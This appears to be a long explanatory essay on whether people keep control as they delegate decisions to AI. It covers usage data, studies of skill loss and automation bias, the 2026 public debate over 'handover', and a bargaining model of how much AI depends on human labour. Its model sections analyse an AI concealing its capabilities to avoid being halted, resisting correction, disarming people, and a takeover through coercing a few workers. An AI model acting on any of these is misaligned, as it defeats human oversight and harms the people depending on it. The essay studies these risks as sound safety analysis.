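The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks part of this change. An AI model sorts samples of conversations by how the person and Claude work together. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands Claude a task and takes the result, or only passes back error messages until the result works. It counts as augmentation if the person refines the work with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check something. In the index, "augmentation" describes a way of working, whether or not the person does better than they would alone.

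In the first report, from February 2025, 57 percent of chat conversations were augmentation and 43 percent were automation. By September 2025 automation led slightly, 49 percent to 47, but in the January 2026 report augmentation led again, 52 percent to 45. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate much more. In September 2025, 77 percent of this use was automation, which is unsurprising because often no one is there to reply.

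The chat figures don't show a steady move toward delegation, but one could be happening outside chat. Suppose 50 of 100 chat conversations are automation, and 20 of those move to an agent. Automation falls to 30 of the remaining 80 chat conversations, or 38 percent, even though people are delegating as much as before.

People may be leaving more decisions to AI as they increasingly use Claude for long tasks in Claude Code, a programming agent, and Cowork, an agent for other office work. In a report on usage in the spring of 2026, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat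 or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. A gap remained even when the products used the same model, so how much people delegate seems to depend partly on which product they use.

This evidence comes from one company's customers, and the company keeps changing both its products and its methods. It is also weak evidence about control, since someone who delegates a translation may give up nothing they care about. In conversations about tasks from better-paid jobs, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in conversations about tasks from the worst-paid jobs, but people also took 1.53 times as many turns, so they had not simply handed the work over to Claude.

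Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and compared their answers with their usage. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and felt their skills were growing in value. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, so the group may have had unusually good reasons for optimism.

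### What relying on AI does to people

People can feel that their skills have improved when they haven't. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but when its users took an exam without AI, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

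Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster either. Those who asked it to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write all the code, but they chose their own approach, so they may already have been more eager to learn.

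AI can also improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. Their teachers had designed the tutor to take them through each problem one step at a time. The students took the test right after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered later.

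These three experiments are better evidence about learning a skill than about losing one. The colonoscopy study is more direct evidence of skill loss, but it wasn't randomized. It found that after experienced doctors got used to AI, they detected fewer growths without it than they had before. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people learn less when AI does the work they needed to practice, but the evidence that experts forget what they know seems weaker.

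People who rely on AI also accept its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

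Experience gives doctors some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct answer about 80 percent of the time when the rating was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A good AI would make far fewer errors than the researchers planted, so it wouldn't harm patients on this scale. But if a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the AI's rare mistakes, they may miss most of them, and the doctors who catch the most learned their job without AI.

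### The dispute over handover

In November 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies argued in public about handover, the deliberate transfer of decisions to AI because people expect it to decide better. The essayist Scott Alexander had defended the idea a month earlier. He distinguishes it from "successionism", the view that AI should rule the Earth even at humanity's expense. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, supporters of handover still put human interests first but think aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best.

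Teslo (2026) criticized the argument in *Handing over humanity*, bringing it to a wider audience. She thinks Alexander favors the most sweeping version he describes, in which people become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She also quotes an employee of a large AI company who considers rule by a benevolent AI unavoidable. He didn't want that outcome but preferred it to everyone dying. She estimates, from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view.

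The case for handing decisions to AI is easiest to see with cars. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in some country, and self-driving cars would kill 8,000. Each year that people insist on driving, 32,000 more people die, many of them passengers and pedestrians who had no say in it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others extend this reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention. In their view, once AI demonstrably does these things better than any person, refusing to hand over control looks irrational, or even unethical. According to her sources, some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

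Amodei's own statements are more limited, though some of them go well beyond cars:

- In February 2026 he said that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, though society will need time to adapt.
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he said that AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to the people working on them.
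- In an essay that year he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He added that they might derive their judgments from human values.

He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that he has often advocated human control of AI in public, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

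Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question with old arguments about autocracy. An autocrat might decide more efficiently, he argued, but that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI finish particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he says that more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases and "will save a lot of lives", but that he would consider limiting AI that builds more powerful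 AI and slowing some uses to give workers time to adapt.

People who follow Amodei closely disagree about whether this was a change of position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The remarks about medicine and safety fit his distinction between tasks and governance. The possible economy he described, in which an AI decides what to reward in people, fits it badly, though describing it doesn't mean he recommends it.

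### The case for staying in charge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea" that month. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published on November 30, goes further. It treats human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

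Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, makes the fullest argument, again speaking for himself. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. The title refers to the belief that machines will inevitably replace people in directing society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people don't agree this is good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". He replies that they have misjudged the pace. Someone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

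That is a fair point about timing, but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome. Ball himself acknowledges that if companies run entirely by AI start to beat companies run by people, many of the basic ideas of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

His objection to treating handover as inevitable is stronger. Someone who thinks it will happen regardless has no reason to ask whether it should, and if enough people in the industry think so, nobody will try very hard to prevent it. Ball is also candid about what he would give up to avoid it. He wants people to keep their autonomy in using AI, even when that sometimes means less security and slower growth. He also wants any high-stakes action by an AI to be traceable to a responsible person or to an organization that people control.

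Amodei accused rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell AI that does more and more work by itself. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation would no longer apply to OpenAI if its proposed limit led it to hold back a system it could otherwise have sold. Each of these companies has a motive to sound like the defender of humanity, because they all compete for customers and investors at a time of public hostility to AI, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only a week before.

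Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes an objection that applies to all of them. A democratic process for a technology this important would begin by deciding whether to build it, and no electorate has voted on that. Lovely quotes Amodei as saying that representative governments might contribute to the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, but that he wouldn't do this now because legislation is so slow. Amodei has also suggested that elected governments might jointly oversee the technology, though he expects this to take years.

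Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any company has a workable alternative to handing control to AI. He thinks every proposal so far, except not building superintelligence, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. One plan he discusses, from the researcher Boaz Barak, would use monitoring to keep people in control and aligned AI systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks this requires a cap on the speed of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set one.

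### Tasks and goals

The comparison with self-driving cars works because people agree on what a car should do. They want to arrive without hurting anyone, they can count the deaths, and they can go back to driving themselves if the count rises. Other decisions meet these conditions less well.

| Decision | How people could tell whether AI does it better | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|
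| Driving a car | Count deaths and injuries per mile | Drive again, while enough of them still can |
| Designing a cancer drug | Test the drug on patients | Refuse to approve it |
| Writing software | Test it, though some flaws take years to appear | Restore the old version, if anyone still understands it |
| Building the next AI system | Test it, though it may behave differently in use | Stop the project, if they still control the system |
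| Deciding who gets what | No agreed test, because people disagree about what is fair | Change the rules, if they still have the power |

For the first three, evidence can settle whether the AI decides better. If good evidence shows that it does, the argument for delegation is strong, and anyone who still refuses should say how many deaths they would accept to keep the decision. In the last row, "decides better" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a standard. An AI could show that its budget would lengthen the average life by two years, but not that two more years matter more than keeping village schools open. A supporter of handover could reply that a wise enough AI would know what people would choose if they thought about it long enough. Perhaps it would, but people who haven't done that thinking would have no way to check.

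People also sometimes want to make a decision because it is theirs. A patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon is sure it would help, and most people think she has that right. This is a much better argument for letting people make personal and political choices than for letting them drive, because a bad driver can kill other people.

However, the line between tasks and goals is blurry. A hospital might ask an AI to allocate its beds to save as many years of life as possible. This objective is measurable, like a task, but it also favors a patient of 20 over one of 70, which is a choice about goals. People still hold the decision if they chose the objective knowingly and review how it affects older patients. If they accepted it only because the AI's figures were better, they have handed over the choice of a goal without noticing.

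### Who could take a decision back?

The chance to reverse a handover can matter more than the odds that it goes well. Suppose people are 90 percent sure that an AI is aligned. If they are right, letting it run society gains them 10 units a year for a century, or 1,000 units. If they are wrong, they lose 100 units a year. They could expect to gain 890 units over the century if they could notice the mistake and take back control after one year, but to lose 100 if they could never take it back. In Alexander's most sweeping version, it is enormously important how people satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned, because they could not correct a mistake afterward.

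The employee Teslo quotes thinks that nobody can stop superintelligence, and that the likely alternative to a benevolent AI in charge is one that kills everyone. If he were right, refusing to hand over control would be dangerous too, and even an irreversible handover could be the better bet. But his argument applies only if people fail to slow AI down, so it gives them no reason to hand over control while they can still slow it down.

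Taking a decision back also requires people who can do the work. Suppose a hospital lets AI read all its scans and stops training radiologists. If its radiologists' ages are evenly spread and each works for 30 years, half will have retired after 15 years and all after 30. If training takes ten years, the hospital has to restart it by year 20 to avoid a gap, before anything has gone wrong to prompt it. By then, only a third of the radiologists remain to teach.

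The hospital could maintain the skill at fairly low cost by having radiologists read one scan in twenty before seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and the radiologists would get the practice and feedback that people in most experiments on human-AI teams never had. However, a hospital under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to drop the exercise, since skipping it would seem to make no difference in any given year.

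Institutions are harder to keep in reserve than skills. A city could hand its traffic lights, bus routes, building permits and budget to AI one at a time, with good evidence for each handover and a promise to review it. Twenty years later the council could still vote to take them back, but it might have no officials who knew how the budget worked, and would have to ask the AI whether the change was wise. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years people will "just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore result from a series of handovers that each looked reversible.

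AI companies may be the first to face this problem. Anthropic says Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code by September 2026, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, warns that AI that builds its successors with too little supervision could improve faster than people can control. Engineers who no longer write the code may find it harder to judge whether the next system is safe, and a company that pauses to let them catch up risks falling behind its competitors. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated, which would at least give governments an idea of how much people still decide.

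## Does AI's need for people protect them?

People who hand decisions to AI keep some power over it as long as it can't run without their work, because they can refuse to build or repair data centers. Butler hoped that this kind of dependence would make machines treat people kindly. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to show how much AI must depend on people for them to stay as well off as they were before AI, and how much it would have to care about them once it no longer needed them.

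### What the two sides bargain over

The model treats all AI systems as one party and all people as the other. The two parties divide a single unit of resources, which stands for land, energy, materials and anything else both can use.

People's payoff from a share x of the resources is 1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>, where s is their productivity. A share of zero gives them nothing, and each extra slice helps them less than the one before. Before AI, they had all the resources and a productivity of 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.63, their no-interaction baseline. If AI makes them five times as productive, they need only a fifth of the resources to reach that baseline, because sx is still 1 (5 × 1/5).

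An AI's capability is how much it produces from the whole unit of resources at full productivity. It reaches full productivity only if people get enough to keep their labor, institutions and infrastructure going. Four other quantities can run from 0 to 1:

| Quantity | Meaning | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's independence | Share of its full productivity that AI keeps without human help | AI produces nothing without people | AI loses nothing without people |
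| AI's alignment | Weight AI puts on people's payoff rather than its own output | AI pays people only for what they provide | AI pursues only people's payoff |
| Cost of conflict for people | Share of their baseline they lose if bargaining fails | They keep everything | They lose everything |
| Cost of conflict for AI | Output it loses if bargaining fails, as a share of the most it could produce | People can't hurt it | People can destroy all its output |

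### The most an uncaring AI would pay

Suppose an AI cares nothing about people and has a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.6. Without people, it can use all the resources but produces only 60. With their help, it is fully productive, but only on the resources it keeps. Giving people 30 percent leaves it producing 70, which is more than it could produce alone, while giving them 45 percent leaves it producing only 55. The most it would give is 40 percent, because beyond that it would produce more alone.

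The same comparison works at any level of independence. An AI that gives people a share x keeps 1 − x, so it gains from the deal only if 1 − x is greater than its independence. People gain only if x is greater than the share they need. Both can therefore gain only if the AI's independence is less than 1 minus the share people need. With a needed share of one-fifth, the limit is 0.8:

| AI's independence | Most it would give people | Can both sides gain if people need 20 percent? |
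|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 percent | Yes |
| 0.6 | 40 percent | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20 percent | No |
| 0.9 | 10 percent | No |

This assumes that keeping people at work takes no more than a fifth of the resources. If it took more, that larger share would set the limit.

The AI's capability doesn't change the largest share it would give people. With a capability of 1,000, the AI in the example would produce 600 alone but keep 700 after giving people 30 percent, so it would still give them up to 40 percent. An AI that becomes more capable without becoming more independent is no less willing to share. Mohseni assumes that independence will rise with capability but doesn't prove it, and grants that it might not if the economy keeps creating new tasks for people.

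The condition also guarantees only that a good deal exists, not that people will get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only what it takes to keep them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is more. Suppose that keeping them working takes 5 percent of the resources, and that they would lose 80 percent of their baseline if talks failed. They would end up with about 35 percent of what they had before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. When Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions, the condition held in 62 percent of them, but people stayed above their baseline without any alignment in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show that being needed is often not enough to protect people.

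Threats can make up for some lost dependence. If an AI's independence is 0.9 but people could destroy 15 percent of its output, it would give up to 25 percent to avoid a fight, which covers the 20 percent they need. But the AI would end up with less than if people didn't exist. The relationship would no longer be a mutualism, and the AI would have a good reason to look for ways to disarm people.

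### Why competition between AIs doesn't remove the limit

Competition between AI systems for human help may not get people the resources they need, even though workers usually do better when several employers want them. Mohseni considers two or more AIs that want to work with people when only one can. At an independence of 0.9, each would bid up to 10 percent of the resources. None would offer the 20 percent people need, because bidding more than 10 percent would leave the winner worse off than the losers.

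Competition could still make a big difference earlier. At an independence of 0.5, it could push people's share up to half, whereas a single AI with strong bargaining power might pay them very little. But AIs that are copies of one model, or that belong to one developer, might not bid against one another. Where AIs do bid, they can drive people's pay up to the full value of their help, but the bidding can't raise that value. Comparative advantage has a similar limit. It implies that people add something to AI's output, but not that they add enough to pay for the resources they need.

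### How much an independent AI would have to care

At an independence of 1, everything an AI leaves to people reduces its own output, so it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. If its capability is 10, giving them a fifth of the resources reduces its output by 2 units and gives them their baseline payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to giving them nothing only if 0.63 × its alignment is greater than 2 × (1 − its alignment), so its alignment must be above about 0.76.

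In general, alignment must be greater than C ÷ (C + 0.63), where C is the AI's capability multiplied by the share people need. At a capability of 100, the AI gives up 20 units to provide the fifth that people need, and the minimum alignment rises to 0.97. Any kind of bargaining would require at least this much alignment. An AI with all the bargaining power would stop giving as soon as the next slice of resources was worth more to it than the benefit to people, so it would need an alignment of about 0.84 at a capability of 10 and 0.98 at a capability of 100.

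The exact figures mean little on their own because they depend on the units used to measure output. Counting the same AI's output in tens instead of ones would lower its measured capability from 100 to 10 and the bound from 0.97 to 0.76. Mohseni relies only on the trend, which holds in any units, that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows.

That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit compared with what that unit is worth to people at their baseline. An AI with an open-ended goal might fit this premise, but one that only had to fetch a cup of coffee would not. The arguments for instrumental convergence support only part of the premise, because they don't establish that the value of extra resources keeps rising with capability. Dropping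 the premise reduced the share of Mohseni's combinations of assumptions that required an alignment of 0.9 or more from 42 percent to zero.

Growth could also keep the requirement down by making people more productive, so that they need a smaller share of the resources. Suppose their productivity is always half the AI's capability. At a capability of 100 their productivity is 50, so they need only 2 percent of the resources. The AI gives up 2 units by leaving them that share, the same amount it gives up by leaving them a fifth at a capability of 10, so the bound stays at 0.76 however capable the AI becomes. But an AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to leave them even 2 percent. Mohseni also doubts that the share can keep shrinking, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

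Training could also teach an AI to value a measure of human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, rather than welfare itself. If the measure rises only half as much as people's real payoff, an alignment of 0.76 with the measure has the same effect as an alignment of about 0.61 with welfare itself.

### If AI leaves people alone

An AI that doesn't need people might still leave them alone. They would then be no worse off than before AI, as Mohseni accepts, although mutualism would end because the AI would gain nothing from them. His prediction that people will end up worse off therefore applies only if AI competes with them for resources.

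However, people may value being able to correct AI as well as having resources, and they could lose that ability even to an AI with modest goals. Mohseni finds that such an AI must care about people to some degree before it will accept correction, at least if it has all the bargaining power and no amount of goods would make up for losing control. The required level of alignment doesn't grow with the AI's capability, but it does grow with the chance that people will use their control to change what the AI does. In one version of the calculation, doubling that chance raises the required alignment from 0.5 to 0.67. Better oversight therefore gives an AI that cares only a little about people more reason to resist it.

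### Making a deal while AI still needs people

People could try to secure good terms before their leverage runs out, but a side that expects to grow stronger can't easily promise to keep today's terms. The same problem can lead to war when power shifts.

Suppose people and AI each get 50 units of output a year now. If AI development continues, they could produce 1,000 units together, but by then the AI would need people so little that it would leave them only 20. People who foresee this will halt development and keep their 50. Both sides would prefer to continue development and split the output so that people get 100 units and the AI gets 900, but people would have to believe the AI's promise to give them that share.

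A fairly well-aligned AI may not solve this problem. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halted development in 65 percent of possible futures when the AI had no alignment, even though both sides could have gained by continuing. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 percent, because the AI was already treating people well and they had more to lose. It fell to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. These numbers depend on the example, but it makes sense that people who like the present arrangement need stronger assurances before they risk it.

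A law or technical safeguard might make the AI's promise believable, but it would have to bind an AI that could later outthink its enforcers. If another AI did the enforcing, people's safety would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If the safeguard were built into the first AI, it would be a form of alignment. Mohseni recommends making such commitments early, because the side with more power when the terms are set will have more influence over them.

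People also need to know when to halt an AI, and the AI may have reason to hide this from them. If people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI does better by appearing weaker, provided that it gives up little by doing so and is unlikely to be caught. In Mohseni's model, this is true even of an aligned AI, since it also expects to be halted. Tests would then fail to reveal which systems were highly capable, and people couldn't treat concealment as proof of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against a rule that halts AI on the basis of capability alone.

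### Which people have leverage?

An AI could depend completely on human work and still pay most people very little. Suppose it needs a mineral that is worth 100 units to it, and either of two towns can supply all it needs. Without a deal, each town would have 10 units. If one asks for 60, the other can ask for 50, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 10. A single town with the only supply, or two towns selling together, could hold out for much more.

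Mohseni proves that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In a worked example, 5 percent of the population controls computing and its supply chain. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. At an independence of just 0.5, everyone else stays above their baseline only if the AI's alignment is at least 0.81. The gap comes from the assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and loses more if talks fail, which the example doesn't prove. But the example shows how people could be better off on average than before AI while most are worse off.

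Chip production has several chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments can use these chokepoints too, by restricting exports. But the power that chokepoints give may not last. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that it depends on how much it costs to switch suppliers and how long it takes to build new capacity.

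Workers at a chokepoint can claim some of this value. Park (2026) reports in iNews24 that Samsung reached a deal in May 2026, one day before up to 48,000 workers were due to strike. The company agreed to a bonus pool equal to 10.5 percent of its chip division's business results. Some employees stood to receive about US$400,000, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Samsung's smartphone staff had much less bargaining power. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that the deal gave chip workers up to 100 times as much as smartphone workers, and that about 18,000 people left the union over it.

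The memory workers were bargaining with their employer rather than with an AI, but the result fits the chokepoint argument well. It also shows that high demand can stop suppliers from undercutting one another. Micron's unions in Taiwan cited the Korean bonuses to ask for more instead of offering to work for less, and memory was in such demand that buyers couldn't find a cheaper supplier. The workers' advantage would shrink if companies built too many memory factories or automated the ones they had.

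### What happened to mitochondria and horses

Mitochondria are an apparent counterexample to the claim that unequal partnerships end. They release energy inside cells, and they descend from bacteria that began living in other cells more than a billion years ago. The host cell controls them because most of their genes have moved into its nucleus, yet nearly all animals, plants and fungi still have mitochondria.

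Mohseni replies that hosts keep mitochondria because they need them, and that at least one kind of host stopped needing them. *Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* recounts how researchers sequenced its genome and found no mitochondrial proteins. Most related organisms rely on mitochondria, or on shrunken versions of them, to make clusters of iron and sulfur that many proteins need. *Iron–sulfur clusters* explains that *Monocercomonoides* instead makes them with a system known from bacteria. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirmed the loss in three related species and dated it to about 100 million years ago.

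This is good evidence that even a very old dependence can end once the stronger partner has a substitute. But it is a rare exception, so a dependence can last an extremely long time if the substitute is hard to get. That offers people only limited comfort, because many companies are trying to replace human labor, whereas nothing was trying to replace mitochondria.

Draft horses are a closer comparison because people replaced them on purpose. A horse could still pull a plow after the tractor arrived, but it needed feed. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of American farming, estimates that growing feed for horses and mules took up about 93 million acres of cropland at its peak in 1915. Tractors freed that land for other uses. In the model's terms, horses still added something, but less than the resources they needed. The number of horses and mules in the US fell from over 25 million in 1920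 to just over 3 million in 1960, according to Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*.

The number of horses later recovered to about ten million (Kilby, 2007, *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*), and people now keep them largely for recreation. Mohseni would call this a care mutualism, which lasts because the stronger side values the weaker one for itself rather than for its work. It has been good for the horses that exist, but people decide how many there are.

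The economist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that AI won't make human labor worthless. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he describes the fate of horses as one of the most common objections to this view. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, and it didn't save them. But the comparison is weaker in one respect, because horses couldn't own farms, form unions or ban tractors. People can do the equivalent, though mostly while AI still needs them.

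### What AI still needs from people in 2026

By one measure, AI still depends entirely on people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests asking how much output a sector would lose if nobody could work in it. Her answer for every major sector is 100 percent. Modern farm machines, for example, make farmers vastly more productive but would go unused without any farmers.

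She describes three stages that AI could pass through in any sector:

| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, AI could just barely keep producing something |
| Parity | Removing AI would hurt output more than removing people |
| Supremacy | Removing people would increase output |

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and says she wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. Parity might follow a couple of years later. She defines full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25 percent. This corresponds to an independence of more than 0.75, close to the 0.8 at which exchange fails in the earlier example. But Mohseni's limit applies to everything AI needs, including chips, factories and power plants, which are much harder to automate.

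Physical limits now hold AI back more than computing does, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). Large data centers draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each and need cooling, water and a connection to the grid. Such limits give people bargaining power only where human work can relieve them, as in a shortage of electricians. A shortage of copper would slow AI down whether or not people existed.

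Electricians are scarce. *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) reports that a lack of skilled workers could slow new data centers despite billions of dollars in funding. In the 12 states building the most data centers, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7 percent a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4 percent across all industries nationwide. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports these figures from the accounting firm KPMG.

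The same boom can leave other people worse off. In the year to November 2026, contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs, while those who wire data centers, factories and offices gained 80,600. One developer told Osmonbekov that a large data center job nearby can take the crews homebuilders were counting on. An industry economist blamed the homebuilding slump mostly on mortgage rates and high prices, so data centers are probably a smaller cause. Even so, this is a mild example of how people could be outbid without any conflict, though for now the bidders are companies rather than AI systems.

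AI also needs people after it is built. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how they curate and refine its training data. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI looks more autonomous than it is because its upkeep is hidden. Its example is a model that five engineers have to retrain every three months.

A bottleneck also gives companies a reason to work around it. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers are turning to technologies they once considered too unwieldy. Meta is testing robots that restart machines and connect network cables in its data centers (TechRadar, *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*). One worker worried that robots could replace up to 80 percent of the human workload, but that figure did not come from a test.

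People also depend on AI, which weakens their threat to stop doing the work it needs. If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on AI, switching it off could hurt people before it hurt anyone who controlled the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that keeping independent backups and rehearsing the switch to them would make a shutdown less harmful.

### How long could the dependence last?

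An AI that relies entirely on people to restore it after breakdowns can't eliminate them without endangering itself, as Lo and Zhao point out. This protection would end with what Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls "self-sufficient AI", a population of AI systems that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips and build new data centers. In January 2026, Cotra thought such AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

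The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10 percent chance that it happens within 20. The two debate their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can work for decades. Even a clever robot isn't much use if its elbow motor wears out every week. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because textbooks leave out so much of what those workers know.

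Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. She expects companies to train AI on what chip workers know because it would be profitable, and expects future systems to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee's best evidence is how slowly delivery robots and self-driving cars have spread after promising starts. That is a good reason to doubt a ten-year forecast. But a delivery robot saves only the cost of a delivery, and a chip factory that could expand without scarce experts would be worth far more.

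Most people could lose their leverage long before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Forty million, for example, would be half a percent of humanity. Lee can imagine AI making all the high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its physical tasks. He hopes nobody would put up with this, and thinks such an arrangement would still require tens of millions of people. These workers could refuse together, but any one of them would be easy to replace.

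Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people AI needs at each step of its production and to track how the number changes. Mohseni similarly recommends monitoring how much of AI's labor, chips and power still requires people. Cotra is particularly worried about the number falling to a few thousand, because an AI that wanted to take over might then need to coerce or win over only a small group of people.

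## Does competition among AI systems favor the helpful ones?

People might be safe even if AI needed them less and less, as long as the systems that spread were the ones that treated them well. Customers abandon products that let them down, and developers retire models that cause trouble. But competition can also favor traits that hurt people, such as being hard to switch off.

### How selection works on software

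Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses web browsers as an example. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but users still abandoned it for Chrome because it was slow and many pages didn't work. Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions for selection, whether or not they want to reproduce. Companies release models that behave differently, build new ones from the code, data and methods of old ones, and retire those that attract few users.

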